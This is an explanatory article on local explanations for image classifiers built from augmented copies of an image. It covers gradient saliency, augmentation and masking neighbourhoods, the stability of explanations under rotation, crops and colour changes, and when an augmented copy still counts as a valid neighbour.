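# Explaining an image classifier's prediction with augmented copies of the image

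## Local explanations and augmented images

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a network made a prediction just by looking at those numbers. A *local explanation* describes why a model gave its output on one particular input. One way to produce one is to alter the picture slightly, many times, and study how the model behaves on the altered versions. The alterations can come from data augmentation, a routine step in training classifiers that shifts, rotates, crops or mirrors images or changes their colours. Explaining predictions with augmented images has no settled name, and work on it is spread across studies of test-time augmentation, saliency maps, sensitivity analysis and the stability of explanations.

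### The classifier and its outputs

Take a photograph of a dog standing on grass, and a classifier with "dog" on its list. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), is old by now, but later classifiers kept its broad plan. The picture enters as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all. Eight layers of computation follow. The seventh yields 4,096 numbers, and the eighth turns those into 1,000 raw *class scores*, one per label. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

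$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "dog" rises when the dog score rises or the cat score falls. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score when generating images to show what a network had learned about a class, because an optimiser can raise the probability merely by lowering the other scores. Explaining a prediction also requires choosing between the score and the probability, and the choice can change the explanation.

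The 4,096 numbers just before the scores are the image's internal *feature vector*. The textbook chapter *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes this last hidden layer as a compact representation of the image, built on earlier layers that might represent eyes, noses or blades of grass and then whole objects such as dogs. Krizhevsky and colleagues used distances between feature vectors to find the training images nearest to a given test image. The feature vector is also useful for explanation because it can differ between two versions of the dog photograph that get the same probability.

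### Why one input is not enough

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.92. A local explanation identifies what led to that score for this photograph, which may differ from what the classifier uses to recognise dogs in general. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the difference with a toy problem in which one class fills a triangle in a plane. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole training set, but near two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them. The paper reports something similar in real data on iris flowers, where one species differs from *Iris versicolor* by its smaller petals and another by its larger ones. Averaging over both species would cancel out these opposite effects of petal size. Similarly, a classifier might recognise most dogs by their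 muzzles but get most of its "dog" score from the lawn in a photograph where the muzzle is in shadow.

We cannot tell from the number 0.92 alone which of these happened. Let $d$ measure how much the picture looks like a dog and $g$ how much of it looks like grass, with both equal to 1 in the photograph. Suppose one model computes its score as $4d$ and another as $4g$. Both return 4 for the photograph. If the lawn is replaced with sand, so that $g = 0$, the first model still returns 4 but the second returns 0. Telling the models apart requires at least one other input, or a derivative, which is a comparison with inputs infinitely close by.

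Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative. If the class score were a linear function of the image $I$, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would give the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near one image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

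One backward pass through the network yields $w$. For each pixel, they kept the largest magnitude among its three colour channels and called the result a saliency map. It marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most. It is one kind of *attribution map*, a map that gives each pixel or region a score for its part in the model's output.

A derivative describes only the effect of vanishingly small changes. The derivative of $P_c$ with respect to its own score is $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is one half, about 0.07 at 0.92 and about 0.001 at 0.999. The gradient of the probability therefore shrinks towards zero on the images the classifier labels most confidently. Baehrens and colleagues noted the extreme case, in which the probability is constant around the point and their explanation is a vector of zeros. Using the raw score avoids this flattening, but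 first-order gradients at one point still carry only limited local information. In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) give this limitation as the reason for collecting gradients from many samples.

Most methods compare inputs, take derivatives, or do both. A few, such as attention rollout, do neither. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention matrices of a transformer's successive layers. This shows the network's internal weighting for one image, but not how the output would change if the image changed. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses it alongside three gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++).

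### Neighbourhoods

The inputs chosen for comparison, together with their probabilities, form a *neighbourhood* around the image, on which we study the model's behaviour. Changing the probabilities gives a different neighbourhood, even if the inputs stay the same. For example, if the dog photograph is rotated by up to 30 degrees, a model that fails only at large angles will look much worse when every angle is equally likely than when most copies are rotated by less than 5 degrees.

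An *augmented copy* is a version of the image changed by a transformation meant to keep its label, and an *augmentation neighbourhood* is a set of such copies. These could show the dog tilted by ten degrees, shifted towards the left edge or in warmer light. A *masking neighbourhood*, used by LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, is a set of versions with parts hidden or replaced, such as one with the dog's head greyed out or one with the lawn greyed out.

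Either kind of neighbourhood can be used to fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the classifier within that neighbourhood. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the procedure as generating new inputs around the image, running the classifier on each, and fitting the simple model to the resulting input-output pairs. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. With a masking neighbourhood, each coefficient can correspond to a region of the image, so the coefficients directly provide an attribution map.

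### What should change and what should stay

If the dog in an image moves twenty pixels to the right, the classifier's probability for "dog" should stay the same, and the part of the attribution map that marks the dog's head should move twenty pixels to the right. The first behaviour is called *invariance*, meaning that the result stays the same when the input is transformed, and the second is called *equivariance*, meaning that the result transforms in the same way as the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, write $\rho$ for the matrix that applies a transformation to an image $x$. A model $f$ is invariant if $f(\rho x) = f(x)$ for every image and every transformation in the set under study, and an attribution method $e$ is equivariant if $e(\rho x) = \rho\, e(x)$.

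Whether an attribution map should be invariant or equivariant depends on the transformation. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, expect invariance under changes of brightness, hue and saturation, which leave every part of the dog where it was. They expect equivariance under rotation, shifting and scaling.

The demand on the map rests on a condition about the model, and for the plain gradient one can see how. Take a shift with wrap-around at the edges, so that $\rho$ merely rearranges pixels and its inverse equals its transpose. Differentiating both sides of $f(\rho x) = f(x)$ with respect to $x$ gives

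$$\rho^T \nabla f(\rho x) = \nabla f(x), \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \nabla f(\rho x) = \rho\, \nabla f(x).$$

If a model is exactly invariant, its gradient moves with the image. But the derivation requires invariance at every image, and a trained network is usually only roughly invariant. Even functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. This fits what Tětková and Hansen observed: the gradient maps of a standard network changed sharply under small alterations, and under rotation the explanations changed far more than the predicted probability did. A changed map also doesn't prove that the explanation method is bad, because an accurate map has to change if the classifier relies on the lawn in one copy and on the muzzle in another.

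Two more terms distinguish these possibilities. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes between an image and its augmented copies, after allowing for any movement that equivariance requires. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model uses. A method that outlined the most dog-like shape in any picture, without using the classifier, would be very stable but unfaithful. Guided Backprop, a modified form of the gradient, comes close to this. It was among the most stable methods in Tětková and Hansen's tests, but it did poorly when they blackened the pixels it ranked highest and measured how far the class probability fell. They cite earlier work which found that the method partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the model.

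Blackening pixels in order of rank belongs to a common family of faithfulness tests. The *deletion score* is the area under the curve of the class probability as one removes pixels in order of attributed importance, so a low value suggests that the map is faithful. The *insertion score* is the area under the corresponding curve as one adds pixels in that order, so a high value is better.

### From training to explanation

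Data augmentation began as a remedy for a shortage of training images. *A survey of synthetic data augmentation methods in computer vision* (2024) defines it as creating new data to extend a training set artificially. The reasons it lists for doing so include a training set that is too small, or one that covers only one condition, such as bright daylight, when the model must also work at night. To train AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut random 224 × 224 patches, and their mirror images, from 256 × 256 images. This enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048, though the resulting examples were highly interdependent. Without the patches, the network overfitted substantially, learning the training images too closely to do well on new ones. They also varied the intensity and colour of the light, because an object's identity does not change with illumination.

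The same paper used augmented copies for prediction as well as training. For each test picture, the network processed ten patches (the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images) and averaged the ten softmax outputs. A year later, Simonyan and colleagues extended this averaging to saliency maps, computing one for each of ten cropped and reflected versions of a picture and averaging the results. They mention this in a single sentence, as a detail of how they made their illustrations.

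Reusing augmented copies has two advantages besides convenience. The first is that an augmented copy is supposed to keep its label, so the right answer for the tilted dog is still "dog". If the probability drops from 0.92 to 0.55, the cause must be how the model treats the tilt. A drop after greying out the dog's head is harder to interpret, because the evidence for "dog" is also weaker. The second advantage is that augmented copies tend to look like photographs. The usual alternative is to add random noise to every pixel independently, and Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that neighbourhoods of this kind can concentrate on inputs irrelevant to the task. A simple model fitted to those inputs may mostly imitate erratic behaviour that the classifier would not show on real pictures.

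### Two uses of the copies

There are two different ways to use the augmented copies. The first is to analyse the model's outputs or feature vectors on them directly. The second is to run another explanation method, such as a gradient, on each copy and average the results.

Direct analysis needs only the classifier. Tětková and Hansen, for instance, altered each picture in equal steps and plotted the probability of its class against the size of the alteration, calling the result a probability curve. For the dog photograph, the curve might stay level under rotation and fall steeply as the hue shifts away from green. That would be evidence that the prediction depends on colour, but it would not show that the lawn was responsible, because shifting the hue also recolours the dog's coat.

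Averaging another method's results produces a map. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write the copies as $T_{c_i}(x)$, with the settings $c_i$ of the transformation drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, and study the average

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} A\big(f, T_{c_i}(x)\big), \qquad c_i \sim \mathcal{Q},$$

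where $A$ is the attribution method and $m$ the number of copies. They restrict themselves to changes such as colour, under which all the maps line up. With mirror images or rotations one has to turn each map back before averaging, or the dog's head will appear on both sides of the picture. The same formula covers SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy versions of an image. Nor does the idea depend on images: *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), a study of frost events, averages explanations over altered data points and gives each a weight inversely proportional to its distance from the original.

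A probability curve records the classifier's outputs on the augmented copies, so errors come from the choice of copies or the reading of the curve. An averaged map can also be wrong because of the explanation method applied to each copy. For example, averaging Guided Backprop maps over a hundred copies of the dog photograph would give a smoother map that still depended little on the classifier.

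## Building a neighbourhood from one image

Analysing the model's outputs and averaging another method's maps both begin with making the copies. The procedure takes an image $x$, a model $f$ and a number of copies $m$:

1. Choose one or more transformations $T$ and list the parameters $c$ that control them, such as an angle in degrees or a brightness factor.
2. Choose a probability distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ over the parameters.
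3. Draw $c_1, \dots, c_m$ independently from $\mathcal{Q}$.
4. Form the copies $T_{c_1}(x), \dots, T_{c_m}(x)$.
5. Run the model on $x$ and on every copy, and store the scores, probabilities or feature vectors.
6. Store each $c_i$ beside the output it produced.

It is easy to forget to record the parameters, because training doesn't use them once the copy exists. For the dog photograph, one record might be a rotation of 7 degrees, brightness multiplied by 1.2 and a probability of 0.88. With a hundred such records, we can see which changes go with low probabilities, and not only how much the output varies. We also need the parameters to rotate an attribution map back to match the original image, or to repeat the same changes on another picture. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui hide one region of a picture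 at a time and apply the same set of augmentations to the whole picture and to each version with a region hidden.

The distribution in step 2 deserves more thought than it usually gets, because the effect of drawing uniformly from a range depends on how the parameter is written. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) multiplies brightness by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 2.5. A factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged, so about 62% of the copies are brighter than the original. Drawing the logarithm of the factor uniformly over the same range would make most copies darker. The same study does use a logarithmic scale for the aspect ratio of an erased rectangle, between 0.3 and 3.3, so that tall and wide rectangles are about equally likely.

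### What each kind of transformation changes

*Geometric* transformations move the contents of the picture. Mirroring, shifting, rotating and shearing (slanting the picture sideways) change where the dog's muzzle is and which way it points, but not its colours. They also keep its surroundings the same, except for effects at the edges of the picture.

*Colour* transformations change the pixel values but leave every part of the dog in place. Brightness raises or lowers all the values, and contrast spreads them out or draws them together. Saturation increases or reduces the differences between the colour channels, and removing it completely gives a greyscale picture. Hue shifts every colour around the colour circle. Colour changes can still destroy shapes, because pixel values have a maximum. A brightness factor of 2.5 sets every channel value above 40% of the maximum to the maximum, so a pale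 dog may lose the outline of its ears.

*Blur and noise* change fine detail but keep the layout. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes details such as fur and grass blades but keeps the broad colours. Noise adds grain to the image.

*Cropping and erasing* remove content. A crop keeps a window of the picture and usually enlarges it to full size, so objects in the window look bigger and the margins disappear. Erasing blanks out a rectangle and leaves the rest unchanged. It counts as augmentation in training, but in an explanation it produces the same kind of copy as masking does. Mixing erased copies with rotated and recoloured ones therefore makes it hard to compare an augmentation neighbourhood with a masking neighbourhood.

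Kharyuk and colleagues measured how often two ImageNet classifiers still gave the correct label the highest probability after each transformation alone:

| Transformation | Range | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.3% | 69.7% |
| Mirror image | – | 56.2% | 69.6% |
| Shift with wrap-around | up to a fifth of each side | 50.4% | 65.9% |
| Rotation, then crop | up to 10 degrees either way | 49.1% | 62.6% |
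| Brightness | factor 0.1 to 2.5 | 49.6% | 64.0% |
| Contrast | factor 0.01 to 3.5 | 46.3% | 61.6% |
| Hue | up to half the colour circle either way | 33.9% | 55.3% |
| Greyscale | – | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Gaussian blur | width 0.1 to 2 pixels | 45.1% | 61.9% |
| Erased rectangle | random size and place | 39.7% | 57.1% |

These figures show that a list of transformations, with its chosen ranges, can include both changes that hardly affect a classifier and changes that severely degrade its performance. An average over all of them would mostly reflect the severe changes. The figures do not rank the transformations in general, since the hue range covers every possible hue while the rotation stops at 10 degrees.

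### Padding and interpolation

To rotate a picture by an angle $\theta$, a program visits each pixel position $p$ of the new picture, measured from the centre, and looks up the colour at the place it came from:

$$(T_\theta x)(p) = x(R_{-\theta}\,p),$$

where $R_{-\theta}$ turns the position back by the same angle. The lookup can fail in two ways, as the place may lie outside the original picture or between its pixels.

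Rotating a square picture by 10 degrees leaves four empty triangles in the corners, which together cover about 7% of the frame. At 30 degrees they cover about 15%. The program must pad them with black, an average colour or a reflection of the picture's edge, and the classifier may react to this padding. Painting the same triangles onto the unrotated photograph tests for this. If the probability of "dog" drops for both the rotated copy and the painted photograph, the padding is at least part of the cause.

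Kharyuk and colleagues avoid filler, but their methods change the image in other ways. They shift a picture by wrapping its pixels round the edge, so whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. This keeps every pixel, but it can put the dog's tail in front of its nose, and it creates a seam where the old edges meet. Some of the sensitivity they measured inside the networks did form bars along the borders. After rotating a picture, they crop it. For a 10-degree turn of a 224-pixel picture, the largest upright square without empty corners is about 193 pixels wide. Stretching that square back to 224 pixels enlarges the dog by 16%, so the test combines the effects of rotation and zoom.

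A new pixel that falls between original pixels needs an interpolated value. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, and bicubic interpolation combines sixteen. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) uses bicubic interpolation for resized crops in training. Averaging softens fine texture, so a rotated copy is usually slightly blurred. Mirror images, quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels avoid this blur because every new pixel lands exactly on an old one. Rotating an attribution map back to the original orientation requires interpolating the map too.

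### Combining transformations and choosing their strength

A copy can undergo several transformations in a row, and their order matters. For example, erasing an upright rectangle and then rotating the picture leaves a tilted blank patch, while rotating first leaves an upright one. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore choose uniformly at random among the $d!$ orders of $d$ transformations. Their larger set has seven transformations, which gives 5,040 orders.

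They also warn that a picture altered too many times is unlikely to represent the original data. In one of their two sampling schemes, the program draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each transformation and applies the transformation only if the number exceeds a threshold. With seven transformations and a threshold of one half, a copy undergoes 3.5 changes on average, and one copy in 128 undergoes none. This scheme makes the parameters dependent, since the rotation angle has no effect when the rotation is skipped, and the dependence restricts the statistics one can later apply to the records.

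The best way to choose the strength of the augmentations is to know how pictures vary in practice. A hand-held camera may tilt by a few degrees but rarely by ninety, and Kharyuk and colleagues rule out upside-down reflections for the same reason. Binder and colleagues mention colour changes in images of tissue samples and mixtures of spectral bands in satellite data. In such fields, one could measure the variation between laboratories or sensors and set the range of the augmentations to match.

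Fast AutoAugment, one of the earlier methods that Müller and Hutter review, searches for transformations under which a trained network still performs well, on the reasoning that these probably preserve the class. This is sensible for training, but it would be circular for an explanation if the network were the one under study, because the search would discard the changes that expose its weaknesses.

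### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

Two samplers built for training can choose augmentations for us. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) has 14 operations, including rotating, shearing, shifting, several colour changes, and an identity operation that leaves the image unchanged. Two less familiar ones are posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, and solarising, which inverts the pixels above a brightness threshold. For each image, the sampler draws $N$ operations, each with probability 1/14, and applies them in sequence at a common magnitude $M$. With $N = 2$ there are $14^2 = 196$ possible sequences.

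The best settings for training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were $N = 2$ and $M = 9$, but stronger distortion worked better for larger networks and training sets. That variation is a reason not to copy $M$ from a training recipe. Cubuk and colleagues also tuned $M$ for accuracy after training, so their best value is a poor guide to how far a picture can change and still count as a neighbour.

The number $M$ is also ambiguous. Cubuk and colleagues place 10 at the maximum of each operation's usual range, whereas Müller and Hutter divide the range into thirty steps. If the maximum rotation is 30 degrees, a magnitude of 9 means 27 degrees on the first scale and 9 degrees on the second, so it is safer to record the angle. Because $M$ is the same for every copy, a RandAugment neighbourhood at $M = 9$ has no gentler rotations in it and cannot show where along the range a prediction begins to fail. Drawing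 the magnitude at random is therefore more useful for explanation. Cubuk and colleagues tried this too, but it made almost no difference to accuracy (97.3% against 97.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs), and they kept the constant version because it has fewer settings.

*TrivialAugment* draws one operation uniformly from the list and one strength uniformly from 0 to 30, and applies nothing else. Müller and Hutter stress that this is not a special case of RandAugment, which uses a fixed strength for all pictures. The resulting distribution is a plain average of the distributions that the single operations produce:

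$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P_a,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of operations. Each copy differs from the original in one named respect, so a drop in the probability of "dog" has an obvious suspect. The cost is that TrivialAugment never shows what happens when the photograph is both tilted and dark. A small sample also contains few copies of each kind: among 32 copies from a list of 14 operations, only two or three will be rotations.

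The default ranges need checking as well. Müller and Hutter's "wide" version rotates by up to 135 degrees and shifts by up to 32 pixels. Pictures in CIFAR-100, one of their test sets, are only 32 pixels wide, so the largest shift pushes the whole picture out of the frame. The wide ranges still trained a more accurate classifier on CIFAR-100 than the narrower ones (84.3% against 83.5%). A few blank pictures do little harm among thousands of training examples, but a blank picture is too unlike a picture of a dog to belong in its neighbourhood.

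Valois and colleagues used both samplers to explain predictions. In their main experiments, they made 32 TrivialAugment copies for each hidden region. They then switched to RandAugment to vary the strength. The quality of their attribution maps held steady up to a certain strength and then broke down, which they attribute to the pictures becoming unrecognisable. That threshold may not hold for another model or image.

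### Vicinities in training

Surrounding an image with a distribution of similar images is an older idea in learning theory. Ordinary training minimises the *empirical risk*, the average loss $\ell$ on the $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

This treats the world as if it contained only those $n$ images. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replace each isolated point with a probability distribution $P_{x_i}$ over its *vicinity*, and minimise

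$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell\big(f(x), y_i\big)\, dP_{x_i}(x).$$

*Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) credits the principle to earlier work by Vapnik, who co-wrote the 2000 paper. If we estimate the integral by drawing copies of each training image, we get training with data augmentation. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* explicitly equates the two and includes changes of brightness and contrast among its examples of a vicinity.

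Chapelle and colleagues present several known methods as cases of this principle, and one of them shows how much the shape of the vicinity matters. Take a linear model $w^T x$ with squared loss, and let the vicinity be the image plus independent noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^T(x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] = (w^T x - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

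The extra term is the penalty used in ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights regardless of what each pixel shows. Tangent-Prop penalises only changes in the output along the directions in which a chosen transformation, such as a small rotation, moves the image. A noise vicinity varies a colour picture in all 150,528 directions, whereas an augmentation vicinity varies it only in the few that its parameters control.

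An augmentation neighbourhood is one such vicinity, taken around the image we want to explain after the model has been trained. Instead of the loss, we study some function $h$ of the output, for instance through its average $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{Q}}\big[h(f(T_c(x)))\big]$. In training, a badly chosen vicinity eventually leads to poor accuracy on new images, but we have no comparable score for detecting a badly chosen neighbourhood of one dog photograph.

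### Three ways to measure distance

How near a copy is to the original depends on how we measure distance. For example, a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels might consist of vertical stripes one pixel wide, with values alternating between 0 and 1. Shifting it sideways by one pixel with wrap-around flips each of the 50,176 pixels from 0 to 1 or back, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is $\sqrt{50{,}176} = 224$. Adding 0.05 to every pixel of the original instead, ignoring the limit at 1, gives a distance of $0.05 \times 224 = 11.2$. By this measure the shift is twenty times as large a change as the brightening, although a viewer would struggle to notice the shift.

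Pixel distance does not grow steadily with the shift. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives a distance of 224, but shifting them by two restores the original image, at distance 0. A half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation averages each 0 with a 1, which turns the image uniform grey, yet the distance is only 112. Real photographs are less extreme, but fur and grass also contain fine texture that a small movement misaligns. Pixel distance also does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts the image about 11.2 from the original, the same distance as brightening every pixel by 0.05.

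Measuring distance in transformation parameters avoids these oddities. A one-pixel shift counts as small when the allowed range is one fifth of the image's width, or about 45 pixels. This is the natural measure for a probability curve. However, different families of transformation have no common unit, so we can't tell from the parameters how many degrees of rotation equal one step of hue. RandAugment's magnitude doesn't solve this, because it expresses each change as a fraction of a maximum that somebody chose. Parameter distance also ignores the image's content. A thirty-degree rotation matters a great deal for a standing dog but hardly at all for a ball.

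The remaining option is to compare the copies inside the model, using the distance $\lVert \phi(T_c(x)) - \phi(x) \rVert$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector. The shifted stripes can then be closer to the original than the brightened copy is. In a network whose convolutions wrap around the edges and move one pixel at a time, shifting the input shifts every internal map, and averaging each map over all positions gives the same feature vector. The shift therefore has distance 0, while the brightening will usually have some positive distance. Practical networks skip pixels and pad their borders, so in them the shift has a positive distance too.

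Valois and colleagues extend this from pairs of pictures to whole sets. They scale each feature vector to length one and use principal component analysis to find the main directions along which a set's vectors lie. They do this for the augmented copies of the full picture and again for the copies with a region hidden, then measure the angles between the two groups of directions. Large angles mean that hiding the region changed the features in a way that augmentation alone did not.

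Feature distance is a poor filter because it depends on what the model responds to. Suppose we kept only the copies of the dog photograph whose features stayed close to the original's. If the classifier relied on green grass, this filter would remove the copies with altered hue first, and colour would seem hardly to matter in the remaining neighbourhood. We can keep those copies by fixing ranges for the transformation's parameters before running the model.

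## When an augmented copy stops being a valid neighbour

Even if the ranges are fixed before running the model, we still have to choose how wide to make them. Three conditions can set the limit, and discussions of augmentation often fail to distinguish them. *Label preservation* means that the copy has the same correct label as the original. *Plausibility* means that the copy is an image the classifier could receive in use. *Similar processing* means that the classifier computes much the same features and output for the copy as for the original.

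Any one of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, an ordinary image with a different label. Label preservation fails alone only if the classifier ignores rotation and labels both images 6. A good digit classifier will change its output, so similar processing fails too. Plausibility can fail alone when the dog photograph is rotated by 10 degrees and its corners are filled with black. The picture still shows a dog, and the classifier may still return 0.92, but no camera leaves black triangles in the corners. Similar processing can fail alone when the camera turns by the width of one pixel. The new photograph is as ordinary as the old one and shows the same dog, but the probability may drop sharply.

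When we analyse the model's outputs directly, the copies must be plausible and keep the original image's label, but we don't require the model to process them similarly because that is what we want to measure. Requiring similar processing makes more sense when we average attribution maps, since the map from a copy that the model processes differently may describe a different reason for the prediction.

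### Copies that change the label

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, write $f^*(x)$ for the true label of an image. In the notation used above, an augmentation preserves the label of $x$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{Q}}\Big[\big\lVert f^*(x) - f^*(T_c(x)) \big\rVert^2\Big] = 0,$$

which means that practically every copy the sampler can produce keeps the label. They prove that if this fails, and a model nevertheless fits all its augmented training copies perfectly, the model must be wrong somewhere. For example, a classifier that has learned to call every upside-down 6 a 6 will misread some 9s.

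The safe range depends on the class. Shifting the hue is harmless when classifying dogs but not when separating ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Balestriero and colleagues looked for such differences by cropping ImageNet photographs to various sizes and running six pretrained networks on the crops. Average accuracy across all classes held up until the crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes, accuracy held up with only 8% of the picture, while for others it began to fall at about 50%. The fragile classes were consistent across the six networks for each kind of alteration, whether cropping, erasing a patch or changing the colour.

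Those percentages matter when the crops come from a training recipe. The usual recipe keeps a share of the picture drawn uniformly between 8% and 100%, so about 24% of its crops keep less than 30% of the picture and about 46% keep less than half. In a neighbourhood of the dog photograph, many such crops would show a paw and some grass, or only grass.

One weakness of the experiment is that it uses the networks' accuracy as a stand-in for the true label. Accuracy may fall because the crop has lost the object, or because the networks fail to recognise an object that is still plainly visible. Agreement among the six networks doesn't show which is the case, because all six learned from the same photographs and may make the same mistakes.

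In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) give a clearer case of a label changing. A tight crop of a car can look like a typical picture from ImageNet's "wheel" class. A network trained on such crops with the label "car" then classifies pictures of wheels as cars, and accuracy on wheels falls even though the wheel pictures were labelled correctly. Their remedy is to crop cars less tightly.

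Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with progressively tighter crops, averaging 20 runs per setting. As the crops got tighter, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored similar networks using labels reassessed by human annotators, which allow several correct answers per photograph. Among the 50 classes that tight cropping hurt most, the average loss shrank from 5 percentage points to 1, and accuracy on barn spiders was now highest with the tightest crops. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from networks switching from one acceptable label to another, though 37 classes still lost more than 4 points.

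When a photograph has several correct labels, a crop can keep one and lose another. If a ball lies beside our dog, a crop that shows only the ball still has a correct label, but not the one we are explaining. Label preservation should therefore mean keeping the label we are explaining. The annotators labelled whole photographs, not crops, so we still lack a direct count of how often a crop removes the right answer.

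### Borders, blur and impossible pictures

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, compared natural and artificial framing on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it in a black 224 × 224 frame, and moved it by one pixel within the frame. A PyTorch ResNet-50 changed its top label for 6.1% of the crops and 20% of the framed pictures. Of the two other PyTorch networks, one changed its label for 6.2% of the crops and 18% of the framed pictures, and the other for 6.8% and 19%.

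The framed pictures show objects at an unusual size, so the black border may not be the only reason the label changes. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time for pictures that nearly filled the frame and about 30% of the time for small ones. They conclude that the picture's similarity to the training images matters most. They also point out that some ImageNet photographs already have black borders, so what counts as plausible depends on where a classifier's images come from.

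Either way, a neighbourhood made of such pictures would make the model seem more erratic than it is on ordinary photographs. Implausible copies can also make a model seem more stable than it is. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested AFC, a network designed to give exactly the same output when a picture is shifted and wraps round its edges. Its features do stay constant under a wrapped shift of one pixel. Shifman and Weiss then moved a 224-pixel window by one pixel across a 256-pixel photograph, so that one column of the scene left the picture and a new one entered, as happens when a camera turns slightly. For each window position, they checked which of 1,300 pictures of the same class had the nearest features. For about 10% of the test images, some one-pixel movement changed which picture was nearest. A test that used only wrapped copies would have missed these changes and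 found AFC perfectly invariant.

A model can handle an implausible picture well and a plausible one badly, so its behaviour doesn't show whether a picture is plausible. *What DINO saw* (2026) studies DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned its features without labels. The study transforms a picture, extracts the features, moves them back into place, and uses a simple linear classifier to label each region. A score of 1 means that the predicted regions match the true ones perfectly. Unaltered pictures scored 0.762, and pictures with a wrapped shift scored 0.760, although no camera could take the shifted ones. Pictures flipped upside down scored 0.476. Quarter turns scored 0.456, although holding a camera sideways produces them.

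We can avoid some artefacts by starting from a larger photograph. A 224-pixel square in the middle of a 256-pixel one can rotate by almost 9 degrees before a corner falls outside, so such copies need neither padding nor zoom. To test for interpolation blur, we can rotate the dog photograph by 7 degrees, rotate it back, and run the classifier on the central part. The dog is then upright again but has been blurred twice. If the probability is lower than on the same part of the original, blur probably explains some of the drop we had attributed to the tilt.

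### Small changes that alter the output

The shifted stripes kept the same feature vector in an idealised network that skipped no pixels. Azulay and Weiss attribute the sensitivity of practical networks to subsampling, which keeps only every second position, or fewer, after some layers. For example, if a detector responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre, the response is kept when the eye falls on an even-numbered pixel but lost when the eye is one pixel further along. In InceptionResNetV2 the subsampling steps combine to a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600.

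Blurring before subsampling should help, since it spreads each response over several positions, but later nonlinear layers can undo the benefit. In one of Azulay and Weiss's examples, a blurred signal becomes $(0, 4, 4, 0)$ after subsampling and its shifted copy becomes $(1, 6, 1, 0)$. Both add up to 8, as they should, but a layer that sets every value below 5 to zero changes the sums to 0 and 6.

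Larger and newer models have not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, with a linear classifier on top, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same, and how often the nearest picture by feature vector did. Each figure appears once for a random shift and once for the worst shift available:

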